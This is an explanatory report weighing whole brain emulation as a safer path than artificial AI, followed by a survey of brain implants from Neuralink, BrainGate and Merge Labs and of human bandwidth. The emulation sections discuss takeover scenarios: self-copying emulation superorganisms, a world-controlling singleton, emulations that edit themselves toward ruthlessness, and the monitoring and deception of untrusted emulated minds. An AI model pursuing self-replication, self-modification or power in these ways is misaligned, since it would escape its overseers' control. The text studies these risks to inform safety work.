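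He gave a similar example about war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Individuals who value their own lives would never accept this, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had built new hardware. Saved copies could also help keep the peace. Two rival states could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and regularly restore them to an earlier state, so that they could report violations without carrying other secrets home. Shulman concluded that emulations would make it easier to form a "singleton", a single authority that controls the world. A singleton could stop the ruthless competition that might otherwise strip emulations of everything humans value, but it could also impose bad values permanently.

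### The case for trusting a copied person

*Superintelligence 27*, notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists three reasons emulation might be safer than AI: people understand better how an emulation would perform, it would inherit human values, and it might lead to a slower increase in machine intelligence. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that emulations should be good at reasoning about humans, and that they only have to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement.

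Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the fullest defence. He considered it a Herculean task to specify values such as fairness in a form that a purely artificial system can use, whereas a copied person already has them. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen the copy for antisocial tendencies, and small errors might do little harm because brains tolerate small disturbances. Eth also argued that an unsafe emulation would be easier to stop, since none of the seven billion existing minds of human-level intelligence had taken over the world. Shulman, however, worried that an emulation could make a million loyal copies of itself, which none of those people could do.

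The second part of the case is speed. Salamon took the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a country with a similar lead could run its researchers a thousand times faster, they could do four thousand years of safety work in that time. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, makes a more modest proposal to run alignment researchers faster rather than make them more productive. In *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, the company Eon Systems now uses a related argument to recruit staff and partners.

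At the five-fold speed that looks feasible for an early emulation, Salamon's four years would become 20. That would still be valuable, but the $350 million a year needed to run one copy would also pay about 875 senior researchers at $200 an hour, who together would work about 40 times as many hours as the emulation. An emulation would be worth the money only if the work couldn't be divided among many people, or if its developers trusted one particular person far more than anyone they could hire.

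That trust depends on copying someone with a known history. Schons's forecast, however, is for a generic brain, and nobody would have worked with the resulting person for 20 years or seen how they behave under pressure. Eth placed a generic brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and a true emulation, so it would lose part of the safety advantage.

### Faults, upgrades and thefts

Even an exact copy of a person would have human faults, including aggression and a desire for power. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions the concern that an emulation may behave less morally than the original because its surroundings and abilities are so different. If someone has behaved decently but never had power over others, her behaviour is little evidence of what she would do with a thousand copies of herself and control of a data centre.

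An inexact copy could be worse than a faithful one. The reading group's notes suggest that preserving someone's values may require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker does. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might pass an interview and write competent software while caring less about other people than the original did. Its developers would face commercial pressure to stop improving it once it could do the job.

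The emulation might then change itself. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a tangled program that is hard to improve one part at a time, and Eth thought this would slow any runaway growth in an emulation's intelligence. He also expected emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. But an emulation would judge each upgrade with the mind it had at the time, so if the first upgrade made it slightly more ruthless, the more ruthless version would decide on the second. Salamon also warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The safest emulation is therefore one that nobody modifies, but it would be no cleverer than the person it came from.

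*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for great care over who is copied first, because the first emulations will influence all later ones. Eth was fairly optimistic because he thought most people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves, and that public debate would improve the choice. He conceded that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves, and that employers in Hanson's economy would select emulations for profit rather than ethics. A company or government that kept its first emulation secret would also avoid public debate.

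Theft of emulations is a danger however good the original person is. Hanson expected most emulations to fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. A thief could interrogate a stolen copy thousands of times, restoring it to its earlier state before trying each new approach so that it wouldn't remember the previous attempts. The thief could also put the copy to work in a false environment where it believed it was still serving its own side.

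*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners of computing time can protect it from theft, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Openness appears to make emulation safer when computers are secure, since no single group gets the technology to itself, but may make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure. The paper tentatively favours open research and free software.

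Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slow processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, with less confidence, that it may help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the first emulations would then be more numerous and presumably would not all be copies of one person. The advice about slow processors conflicts with Salamon's hope for researchers who think a thousand times faster, because hardware slow enough to give society time to adjust would also give emulated safety researchers little advantage over biological ones.

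### The people who would be copied

Because scanning requires a dead brain, the first volunteers would have to die, or already be dying. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also considers a gradual process in which technicians replace parts of a living brain over time. This might feel more like survival, but nobody can make artificial parts that take over from working neurons.

Even if an emulation works, the volunteer may not survive as the copy. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation is not necessarily conscious, unless consciousness depends only on how a system functions. Even a conscious emulation may not be the same person as the volunteer. One difficulty is that technicians could start two copies at once. Each would remember being the volunteer, but they would be two people from then on, and it is hard to see why either has the better claim to being the volunteer.

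The argument for safety does not depend on whether the original person survives in the copy, because a trustworthy copy is useful either way. But people who believe that a copy is enough for survival will be more willing to be scanned, and they are also the most likely to accept deletion for the sake of another copy. Early emulations might therefore be closer to Shulman's superorganisms than emulations of a random sample of the population would be.

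If emulations can suffer, many of the measures that make them safe also wrong them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is too disordered to have beliefs. Engineers then adjust her for the computing equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, while she passes through states like dreaming or psychosis. Once she is coherent, the company secretly places her in virtual situations to test her behaviour.

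Emma has to be deceived, watched and altered because her makers can't yet trust her. Bradley and Saad argue that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. They think developers should delay building such systems until they can align them without mistreating them. Emma's story is deliberately extreme, and a faithful copy of one healthy person might never go through her early stages. But every project will produce failed emulations before its first success, and some of those may be conscious. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports Sandberg's warning that emulating an animal's brain also raises ethical problems, so those problems could begin with the mice that researchers emulate first.

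If emulations aren't conscious, both the objection to deleting them and one of the main attractions of uploading disappear. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats the chance that uploads have no experiences as a reason not to upload people.

### Stopping halfway

One of Bostrom's objections would apply even if emulated people turned out to be kind and well treated. He argued that research on emulation may produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulated person. An AI that only borrows the brain's principles could have some of the brain's abilities without human compassion.

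Eth agreed that this would be the worst of the three outcomes:

| Route | Main safety advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Purely artificial | cleaner design, easier to align than a neuromorphic one | designers must specify human values, and it may improve itself very fast |
| Neuromorphic AI | none that the other two lack | as messy as a brain, but without inherited human values |
| Whole brain emulation | has the values of the person copied, and is easier to screen | the research may lead to neuromorphic AI first |

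He drew the comparison as a J-shaped curve. As designs become more like a brain, they first become less safe, because they are harder to understand and direct. Safety rises again only when they come very close to a human brain, and it then exceeds that of the purely artificial route.

Partial progress is dangerous, and some critics conclude that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. A team must be able to emulate small pieces of a brain before it can emulate a whole one, and AI companies are well equipped to use those pieces. Shortcuts add to the danger. If modellers don't know how a certain kind of neuron learns, they can train an artificial network to fill the gap, but it is much easier to train a network to be useful than to be like a human. The result might resemble a person for half a minute and then stop resembling one while remaining highly capable.

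Secrecy would help only if a very large project could prevent leaks for many years. Leaving the learning rules out of an emulation would keep the most valuable information from AI developers, but an emulation that can't form new memories could do little beyond what a language model can already do.

There are several replies to the worry that emulation research would speed up AI. AI has borrowed relatively little from neuroscience so far, although this may be because neuroscience has not yet discovered much worth borrowing. Some emulation research is also less risky, since a project that only maps brains reveals less about learning than one that measures how synapses change. And some companies are already searching for the brain's algorithms to use in AI, so emulation researchers may add little to what those companies would find anyway.

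Eth's own reply was to favour tools that help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He proposed nanoscale probes that would record chemical signals inside a living brain, arguing that a faithful copy needs such details and a brain-inspired design may not. Suppose neuromorphic AI were due in 2050, emulation in 2053 and purely artificial AI in 2070. If the probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation would come first, in 2043. But if purely artificial AI arrives in 2035, the probes would not change which comes first. Rapid AI progress since 2017 has weakened both the case for Eth's probes and the fear of neuromorphic spillover, because developers are approaching human-level AI without borrowing much from the brain's design.

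### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's second objection is that emulation would not replace the transition to artificial superintelligence. A purely artificial system doesn't have to keep the brain's architecture, so it can probably become more powerful than any emulation, and someone will eventually build one. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI, rather than the arrival of AI alone.

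The comparison is easy to write down. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from AI when emulations already exist. Emulation first is safer only if:

e + (1 − e) × b < a

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent. Then b must be below about 16 per cent, so emulations would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth to offset the danger they add. If they halved the danger from AI to 10 per cent, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent, a clear improvement. Now suppose that the attempt might instead produce neuromorphic AI, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the chance of producing neuromorphic AI were much more than one in five, the improvement would disappear.

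The main question is how much safer emulations would make the later transition to superintelligence. The reading group's notes give some of Bostrom's reasons for thinking they would help. A new AI would less easily overwhelm fast and numerous emulations, and a mind is probably easier to control when it is not so far ahead of its controllers. The first group to develop emulation might also get a long enough lead to build AI without racing anyone. Eth added that fast-thinking emulations could give an AI system far more feedback about human values than biological people can. Using Hanson's predictions, he also expected emulations to be more patient and make fewer mistakes.

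Hanson's economy also gives a reason to expect the opposite, because it is much more competitive than today's. Eth admitted that firms fighting to survive might treat safeguards as optional. A slower transition also gives more groups time to catch up, and Bostrom considered this dangerous because several rival powers may find it harder to agree on limits. According to the notes, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition less risky, but that the overall effect was unclear once a second transition was included. Eth still thought it better for emulation to come first, provided that the effort didn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before it.

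### Why it would take a pause

Both sides of that argument assume that emulation could come first. On current forecasts, it could do so only if governments halted work on more advanced AI for years. Developers would have to stop improving systems that are cheaper than emulations and easier to upgrade, and wait for a technology that may not work. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban more powerful AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and researchers are only attempting the first human emulation in 2080.

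A pause of a year or two might be enough if AI did much of the brain research. But governments would then have to pause AI development after AI became capable enough to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience and before the dangerous transition happened.

A pause in AI development long enough for emulation also gives biological researchers more time to work on AI safety. If the pause is stable, they may not need emulated colleagues, and there is no hurry to produce any. A fragile pause may collapse before the first brain has been scanned. Emulated researchers would make the most difference if the pause lasted long enough to build them but not long enough for biological researchers to finish the work.

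## Brain implants for paralysis and speech: how much they transmit

Emulating a human brain is probably decades away, but brain-computer interfaces already work in people, because they don't require copying a brain or knowing how it thinks. People who can no longer move or speak often still produce the brain activity that used to control their muscles, and an implant can record this activity and turn it into cursor movements or words. Some of the best results come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, and from BrainGate, a trial that several American universities and hospitals run together. Both recruit people with severe paralysis, many of whom have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement.

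### From electrodes to words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a BrainGate speech implant used by Casey Harrell, a man in his forties with ALS whose own speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Each electrode is a needle 1.5 millimetres long. Wires run under the scalp to sockets on the skull, where a carer plugs in cables.

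The electrodes measure voltage 30,000 times a second. Software subtracts the noise that all the electrodes in a grid share, then counts a spike whenever the voltage dips to 4.5 times its typical size. It also measures the signal's power at the frequencies typical of spikes. With two measurements from each of 256 electrodes, the next stage receives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

That stage is the decoder, a neural network that estimates which speech sound Harrell is attempting. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English and for silence. To train it, the researchers showed him sentences on a screen and recorded his brain activity while he tried to say them. Nobody could mark exactly when he attempted each sound, so they used a training method that needs only the order of the sounds and infers their timing.

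A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. When Harrell finishes speaking, a larger model picks the most plausible of several candidate sentences. With the newest decoder, this last step usually takes about 1.8 seconds, or around five for sentences of 20 words or more. The language models correct many of the decoder's mistakes, but they can also turn a poor reading into phrases he never intended, such as "the premium waters for the anna doll", which appeared in a sentence he marked as incorrect.

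The signals also drift from day to day, so a decoder may become less accurate within days. Users of earlier implants often had to stop and recalibrate. Harrell's decoder keeps training in the background while he talks, using sentences he has confirmed as correct. The software sets aside about a third of the new sentences as a test and keeps an updated decoder only if it does better on them. It also mixes in recordings from earlier days so that the decoder doesn't adapt too closely to one day's signals.

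Cursor control is simpler. Every 10 milliseconds, a smaller network estimates how fast and in which direction Harrell wants the cursor to move. During training he tries to move it to a target, and the software assumes he always means to move it straight there. At first he imagined moving his right hand, but he eventually stopped thinking about it and just moved the cursor. He still has to calibrate this decoder every day, which takes about nine minutes.

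Neuralink uses different hardware, which Vance describes in *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a disc of skull from the company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, so that a robot could sew very fine threads into his motor cortex. The threads carry about 1,000 electrodes, and a coin-sized device transmits their signals wirelessly. With both kinds of implant, as *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains, the user has to make a deliberate effort, such as trying to say a word or imagining a finger movement. Neither kind reads stray thoughts or memories.

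### Measuring a cursor in bits

To measure cursor control, researchers show the participant a grid of squares and highlight one at a time for the participant to select. They calculate the bit rate, B, as follows:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time

N is the number of squares, and the logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no choices that one selection is equivalent to. The formula leaves one square out of the count, as if it were a delete key. It subtracts the number of wrong selections from the number of correct ones because, in real typing, the user would have to make another selection to delete each mistake.

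Suppose a participant selecting squares on a 30-by-30 grid gets 63 right and three wrong in a minute. Subtracting the errors leaves 60 net selections, or one a second. Each counts as log₂(900 − 1), or about 9.8 bits, so the bit rate is about 9.8 bits per second. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second.

Bit rate depends partly on the number of squares in the grid. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath et al., 2017) reports average rates of 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second for three BrainGate participants using a grid of 36 squares. The best of them reached 4.2 bits per second on a grid of 81. The bit-rate formula implies that his net selections fell from about 43 a minute to about 40, but each one carried more information.

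Harrell scored 2.9 with his implant on a grid of 196 squares, although the electrodes are in a speech area. Card and colleagues also tested him with an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze and needs no surgery, and he scored only 0.8 on the same grid. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he scored 2.6 with the eye tracker and 1.7 with the implant. An implant may therefore be no better than an eye tracker for someone who can still move their eyes and only needs a few large buttons.

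Neuralink reports scores more than double the best result from 2017. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024, when only 15 per cent of his electrodes were still active. Tesla Mag, a French site that compiles the company's announcements, reports that several participants have since reached the range of mouse users, and that one, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week. These are company figures, and they compare individual participants' scores, probably their best, with an average for mouse users.

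### Typing and speech

Neuralink had 21 participants by late January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November. Some of them type by imagining finger movements that the software matches to letters, and the company says they have reached 40 words a minute. BrainGate researchers tested a similar method on two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. The participant with the spinal injury reached that speed, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and the other typed more slowly. Neuralink's typing may be nearly twice as fast, but the speeds can't be compared fairly without its error rate.

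Speech is faster than typing. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced early results from VOICE, its trial for people who have lost the ability to communicate. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8 per cent, or about one word in 17. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the company plans to enrol about six people, and that the trial will mainly count harmful events over 12 months, with speech as a secondary measure. Neuralink has not said what task the participant performed or how stable the result was. Reading prepared sentences is easier to score than conversation, and a peak speed would be less informative than an average.

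University teams had already reached similar speeds. Huxiu's *Neuralink公布VOICE项目早期数据* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares Neuralink's result with two studies from 2023. A Stanford team decoded one person's attempted speech at 62 words a minute but got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with another participant. Neuralink's decoding was more accurate than Stanford's and came close to the San Francisco team's speed.

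Neuralink's 94.2 per cent accuracy within a week is in line with Harrell's early results. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reports that his decoder got 90.2 per cent of words right on the second day, after about two hours of training, and later held steady at 97.5 per cent. Neuralink's participant was much faster than Harrell, who at first managed only about 30 words a minute. But Harrell sped up to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring. Speed therefore depends on the speaker's body and technique as well as on the implant.

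The June 2026 study of Harrell's home use is the best evidence that an implant can be useful in daily life. He used his implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and produced about 183,000 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. Without it, he could manage 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. He has kept a full-time job. The software imitates his voice from before his illness, and UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) quotes him on the pleasure of watching his wife's eyes when she hears it.

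Accuracy at home was lower than in formal tests. When Harrell copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. When he composed his own sentences, he rated 92 per cent as at least mostly correct. That includes 53 per cent that the software got exactly right the first time, 13 per cent that he corrected by hand, and 26 per cent that he rated "mostly correct", by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. One of these read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". His family can probably guess what he meant from context, but a stranger might not.

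### Rival designs

Paradromics, an American competitor, reports a far higher transmission rate for its wireless Connexus implant. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second with a 56-millisecond delay, in measurements over ten months after implantation. That is at least 20 times the rate of a typical mouse user. But the benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, and no patient has communicated at anything like that speed. If the device performs as well in people, the limit may be how fast they can form and express their intentions.

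The company is right that delay matters. A decoder that waits for more data before choosing a word can be more accurate, so two implants that produce the same number of words a minute may feel very different in conversation. A two-second pause is bearable when writing an email but makes it hard to interrupt someone or tell a joke.

Synchron, another competitor, avoids opening the skull by passing its electrodes into the brain through blood vessels. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink* describes this as safer but mostly limited to clicks and simple choices. Electrodes on the brain's surface offer a similar compromise. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, one man with ALS used six spoken commands, enough to operate a few applications but not to hold a conversation. The system decoded them with a median accuracy of about 91 per cent over three months without recalibration.

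### What can go wrong

Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after the operation, which is why so few of his electrodes still worked when he set his record. Improved software made up for much of the loss. Neuralink then made changes, and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It still plans to anchor the threads better, so the problem may not be completely solved. It also plans to increase the number of electrodes to 3,000.

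The company also says that the device has caused no serious harm, but 21 people are too few to rule out fairly common complications. If an implant seriously injured one person in ten, there would still be an 11 per cent chance of seeing no serious injuries in a group that size. Opening the skull carries a risk of infection and bleeding. No one knows how long the threads will last, because the oldest implant, Arbaugh's, is less than three years old. BrainGate's electrodes are stiffer, and after 19 months in Harrell, more than 90 per cent of those in each grid still detected spikes.

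BrainGate's system has practical drawbacks too. Its cables pass through the skin, and it needs four computers on a cart, so Harrell can't take it out of the house. A carer spends about 20 minutes setting it up each day. Harrell usually presses on-screen buttons with an eye tracker, though he can use the cursor decoder instead. A reviewer in the paper's *Peer Review File* pointed out that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. A wireless implant avoids the cables but depends on a battery inside the body.

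Users also depend on whoever maintains the system. For the first nine months, Harrell could use his implant only when a researcher was present, two to four times a week. Once the trial's terms allowed his carers to connect it, his use of the same implant rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Owners of a commercial implant would rely on its manufacturer for the decoder, the phone app and repairs. If the company closed or abandoned the product, they would still have electrodes in their brains but might lose the ability to speak through them. During its trials, Neuralink pays for the device, the surgery and participants' travel, but a patient who bought an implant would need assurance about who would pay for its upkeep.

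No regulator has approved a Neuralink device for sale. In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company permission to start LINK, a pivotal trial for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a manufacturer uses to show that a device is safe and effective. Neuralink calls LINK the first such trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. The company has not announced the trial's size or length, and even a successful result would not automatically allow it to sell the implant (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

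### Starting an AI agent by thought

In October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant, trying out new features with him and his wife. Tesla Mag lists eight prototypes. One lets him make phone calls in his synthetic voice, and another detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. A third connects the implant to Grok, the AI system made by Musk's company xAI. The participant thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which a Grok agent carries out on his computer.

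This could help him a great deal. Booking a train might take dozens of cursor movements and clicks, any of which can go wrong, whereas a ten-word request takes eight seconds at 75 words a minute. But an able-bodied person can give the same agent the same request through a microphone in about four seconds, at 150 words a minute. The agent does the extra work in both cases, so for a healthy user the implant adds nothing to speaking or typing.

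Errors also matter more when an agent acts on the text. With 5.8 per cent of words wrong, and assuming that mistakes fall at random, a ten-word request has a 55 per cent chance of containing no errors. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a wrong date or name could lead the agent to buy the wrong ticket. The user would need to check the text first, which would take up some of the time saved. CHIP, a Polish technology magazine, points out that Neuralink has tested the feature with only one person and has released no data on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

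In these systems, the AI agent runs on computers outside the skull and receives the words that the user tries to say. It has no access to his knowledge or reasoning beyond what he puts into those words, and he gets its answer through his eyes and ears. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which does not describe this arrangement.

### Compared with a healthy person

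Pandarinath and colleagues give typical speeds for able-bodied people, which makes it possible to compare the implants with ordinary ability:

| Task | Implant results | Able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | more than 10 bits per second (Neuralink, one participant) | 8–10 with a mouse (Neuralink's figure) |
| Typing | 40 words a minute (Neuralink); 22 (BrainGate) | 40–60 on a keyboard; 12–19 on a phone |
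| Speaking | 75 words a minute (Neuralink, one participant); 56 over nearly two years (BrainGate) | 90–170 |

Only the cursor result is above the normal range, and only slightly. The typing results are better than typing on a phone, but at best they match a slow touch typist. None of the speech implants is as fast as ordinary conversation.

No device has yet raised a healthy person's ability above normal, but the trials enrol people with serious disabilities, so nobody has tested this directly. The closest case is a participant in the 2017 study who had ALS but could still move her fingers skilfully. She controlled the cursor by moving her thumb and index finger, or imagining moving them, and averaged 2.2 bits per second, about a quarter of what a mouse user manages. When the researchers asked her to keep her hand still, she found it difficult, and her fingers still moved slightly. The implant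 used much the same brain activity as her hand, so it did not give her an extra channel to use while her fingers did something else.

Musk predicted on 30 October 2026 that within a few years Neuralink's users would communicate faster than the fastest human speech or typing. The company has published no date or speed for this. Its stated goal for VOICE is 140 words a minute. That would restore normal conversation to people who have lost it, but would give a healthy speaker no advantage.

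## Merge Labs and the case for a high-bandwidth link to the brain

Merge Labs, a San Francisco company that Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to build a brain-computer interface that both patients and healthy people would want to use. The company came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Altman also runs OpenAI, which will help Merge build AI models for its research. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), Merge is thinking "in decades rather than years".

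### Reading the brain with sound

Electrodes detect only the neurons close to them, and most implants reach no more than a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear, can travel many centimetres through soft tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes Merge's plan to combine ultrasound with proteins that join with neurons and make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Ultrasound can also change the activity of neurons, so the same equipment might one day send signals into the brain.

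Mikhail Shapiro, a Merge co-founder and Caltech professor, describes these proteins as the ultrasound version of the glowing proteins and light-controlled cells that neuroscientists use in animals. His lab has long worked on gas vesicles, which are hollow protein shells that scatter sound strongly and help some microbes float. Merge has not said which proteins it will use.

Without such proteins, ultrasound can follow brain activity only indirectly, through the blood. A functional ultrasound device sends pulses into the brain and records the echoes from moving red blood cells, which show the speed and direction of blood flow. Active neurons need more blood, so changes in flow show roughly where activity is rising. But the flow takes about a second to start changing and several seconds to peak. This delay comes from the blood vessels, so a better scanner would not remove it. The sound takes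 only about 0.13 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres into the brain and back.

Sumner Norman, another co-founder, puts the resolution at 100 microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons, so each measurement is an average over a small group of cells. Resolution also trades off against depth. Sound with a wavelength of 100 microns has a frequency of about 15 megahertz. Tissue absorbs most of it within a few centimetres, so Merge can't expect the sharpest images from the deepest parts of the brain.

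The best demonstrations so far come from monkeys. In 2021 Norman, Shapiro and colleagues used functional ultrasound to predict which way a monkey would move its eyes or arm, and Griggs and colleagues later did this in real time for up to eight directions. Choosing correctly among eight directions conveys three bits. If each choice needed five seconds of blood-flow data, the rate would be 0.6 bits per second, whereas Neuralink's fastest cursor user has exceeded 10 bits per second.

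The adult human skull weakens and distorts the sound, so researchers have mostly worked with patients who have a gap or an artificial panel in the bone. Rabut and colleagues (2024) recorded one man's brain activity through an acrylic window in his skull while he played a simple video game and a guitar. Norman and a third Merge co-founder, Tyson Aflalo, previously ran Forest Neurotech, a non-profit whose team detected signals linked to hearing in patients with brain injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). These experiments measured only blood flow, so they don't show that Merge's proteins would work.

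Merge says it will "avoid implants into brain tissue", but its first device might still require a surgeon to open the skull and place it on the dura, the membrane around the brain. An external device might follow.

Will Biederman, who founded Forest with Norman and Aflalo, is trying to build the external device first. His company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 and will license its ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Biederman developed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early implants, but he told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. Bridge's wearable device would need neither surgery nor added proteins, but it would be slow because it measures blood flow, which changes slowly.

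Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants users to inhale nanoparticles and wear a headset whose magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026. At an event, the company showed a headset that did not work, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

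All these companies are still far from matching ordinary equipment. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that volunteers pointed at targets at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, an existing device that needs no surgery.

### The argument for merging

Altman wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that he expected AI to surpass humans. He thought merging with machines was probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He used "merge" loosely, and believed that phones, social media and search engines had already started the process. The Nation (2026) contrasts the post with his milder statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

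Elon Musk argues that information moves too slowly between people and computers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow." On this view, people think much faster than they can speak or type, and most of what they think never reaches the computer.

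OpenAI gave a more modest reason for investing in Merge, saying that interfaces could offer "a more direct way to express intent" (TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*). Merge co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as artificial general intelligence, because it would help people understand more and be more creative.

Supporters of merging therefore claim that a link would make people more capable and advanced AI less dangerous, but it could do one without the other.

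### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom doubted that implants would add much for healthy people, who can already use a computer without surgery, and pointed out that the eye takes in a great deal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the human retina's output at about ten million bits per second, an estimate researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells. Allowing for the predictability of English, a 2,000-character page contains about 2,000 bits, so the eye could in principle deliver 5,000 pages a second, but adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute.

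The delay comes from understanding, which Bostrom argued a cable into the brain would not speed up. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain represents ideas in its own way. A pattern of activity that means "chair" to one person may mean nothing to another. Language solves this problem by giving people shared words, and an interface that bypassed words would need another solution.

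A formula in *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work with AI agents, makes it possible to estimate how much time a faster link would save. If an exchange contains I bits of information, and a share a of it goes from the person to the agent, the exchange takes

t = aI / r₁ + (1 − a)I / r₂

where r₁ is how fast the person can express the request and r₂ is how fast they can take in the reply. Suppose someone spends ten seconds speaking a request of 25 words and receives a 400-word answer, which takes about 100 seconds to read. An implant that sent the request instantly would cut the exchange from 110 seconds to 100, a saving of 9 per cent. To save much more, it would have to make the person understand the answer faster.

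### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, challenge Musk's assumption that the mind is much faster than the fingers. They collected measurements from nearly a century of laboratory research, games and memory contests, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the measure is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

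They count only the differences that matter to the task. An expert typist copying a text at 120 words a minute strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, rather than the four or five that the choice of keys might suggest, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys do not count, because they do not change the text.

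Slow hands might still be limiting a faster mind, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder took 5.5 seconds to study the cube and about seven to make the moves. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

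| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying English text | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

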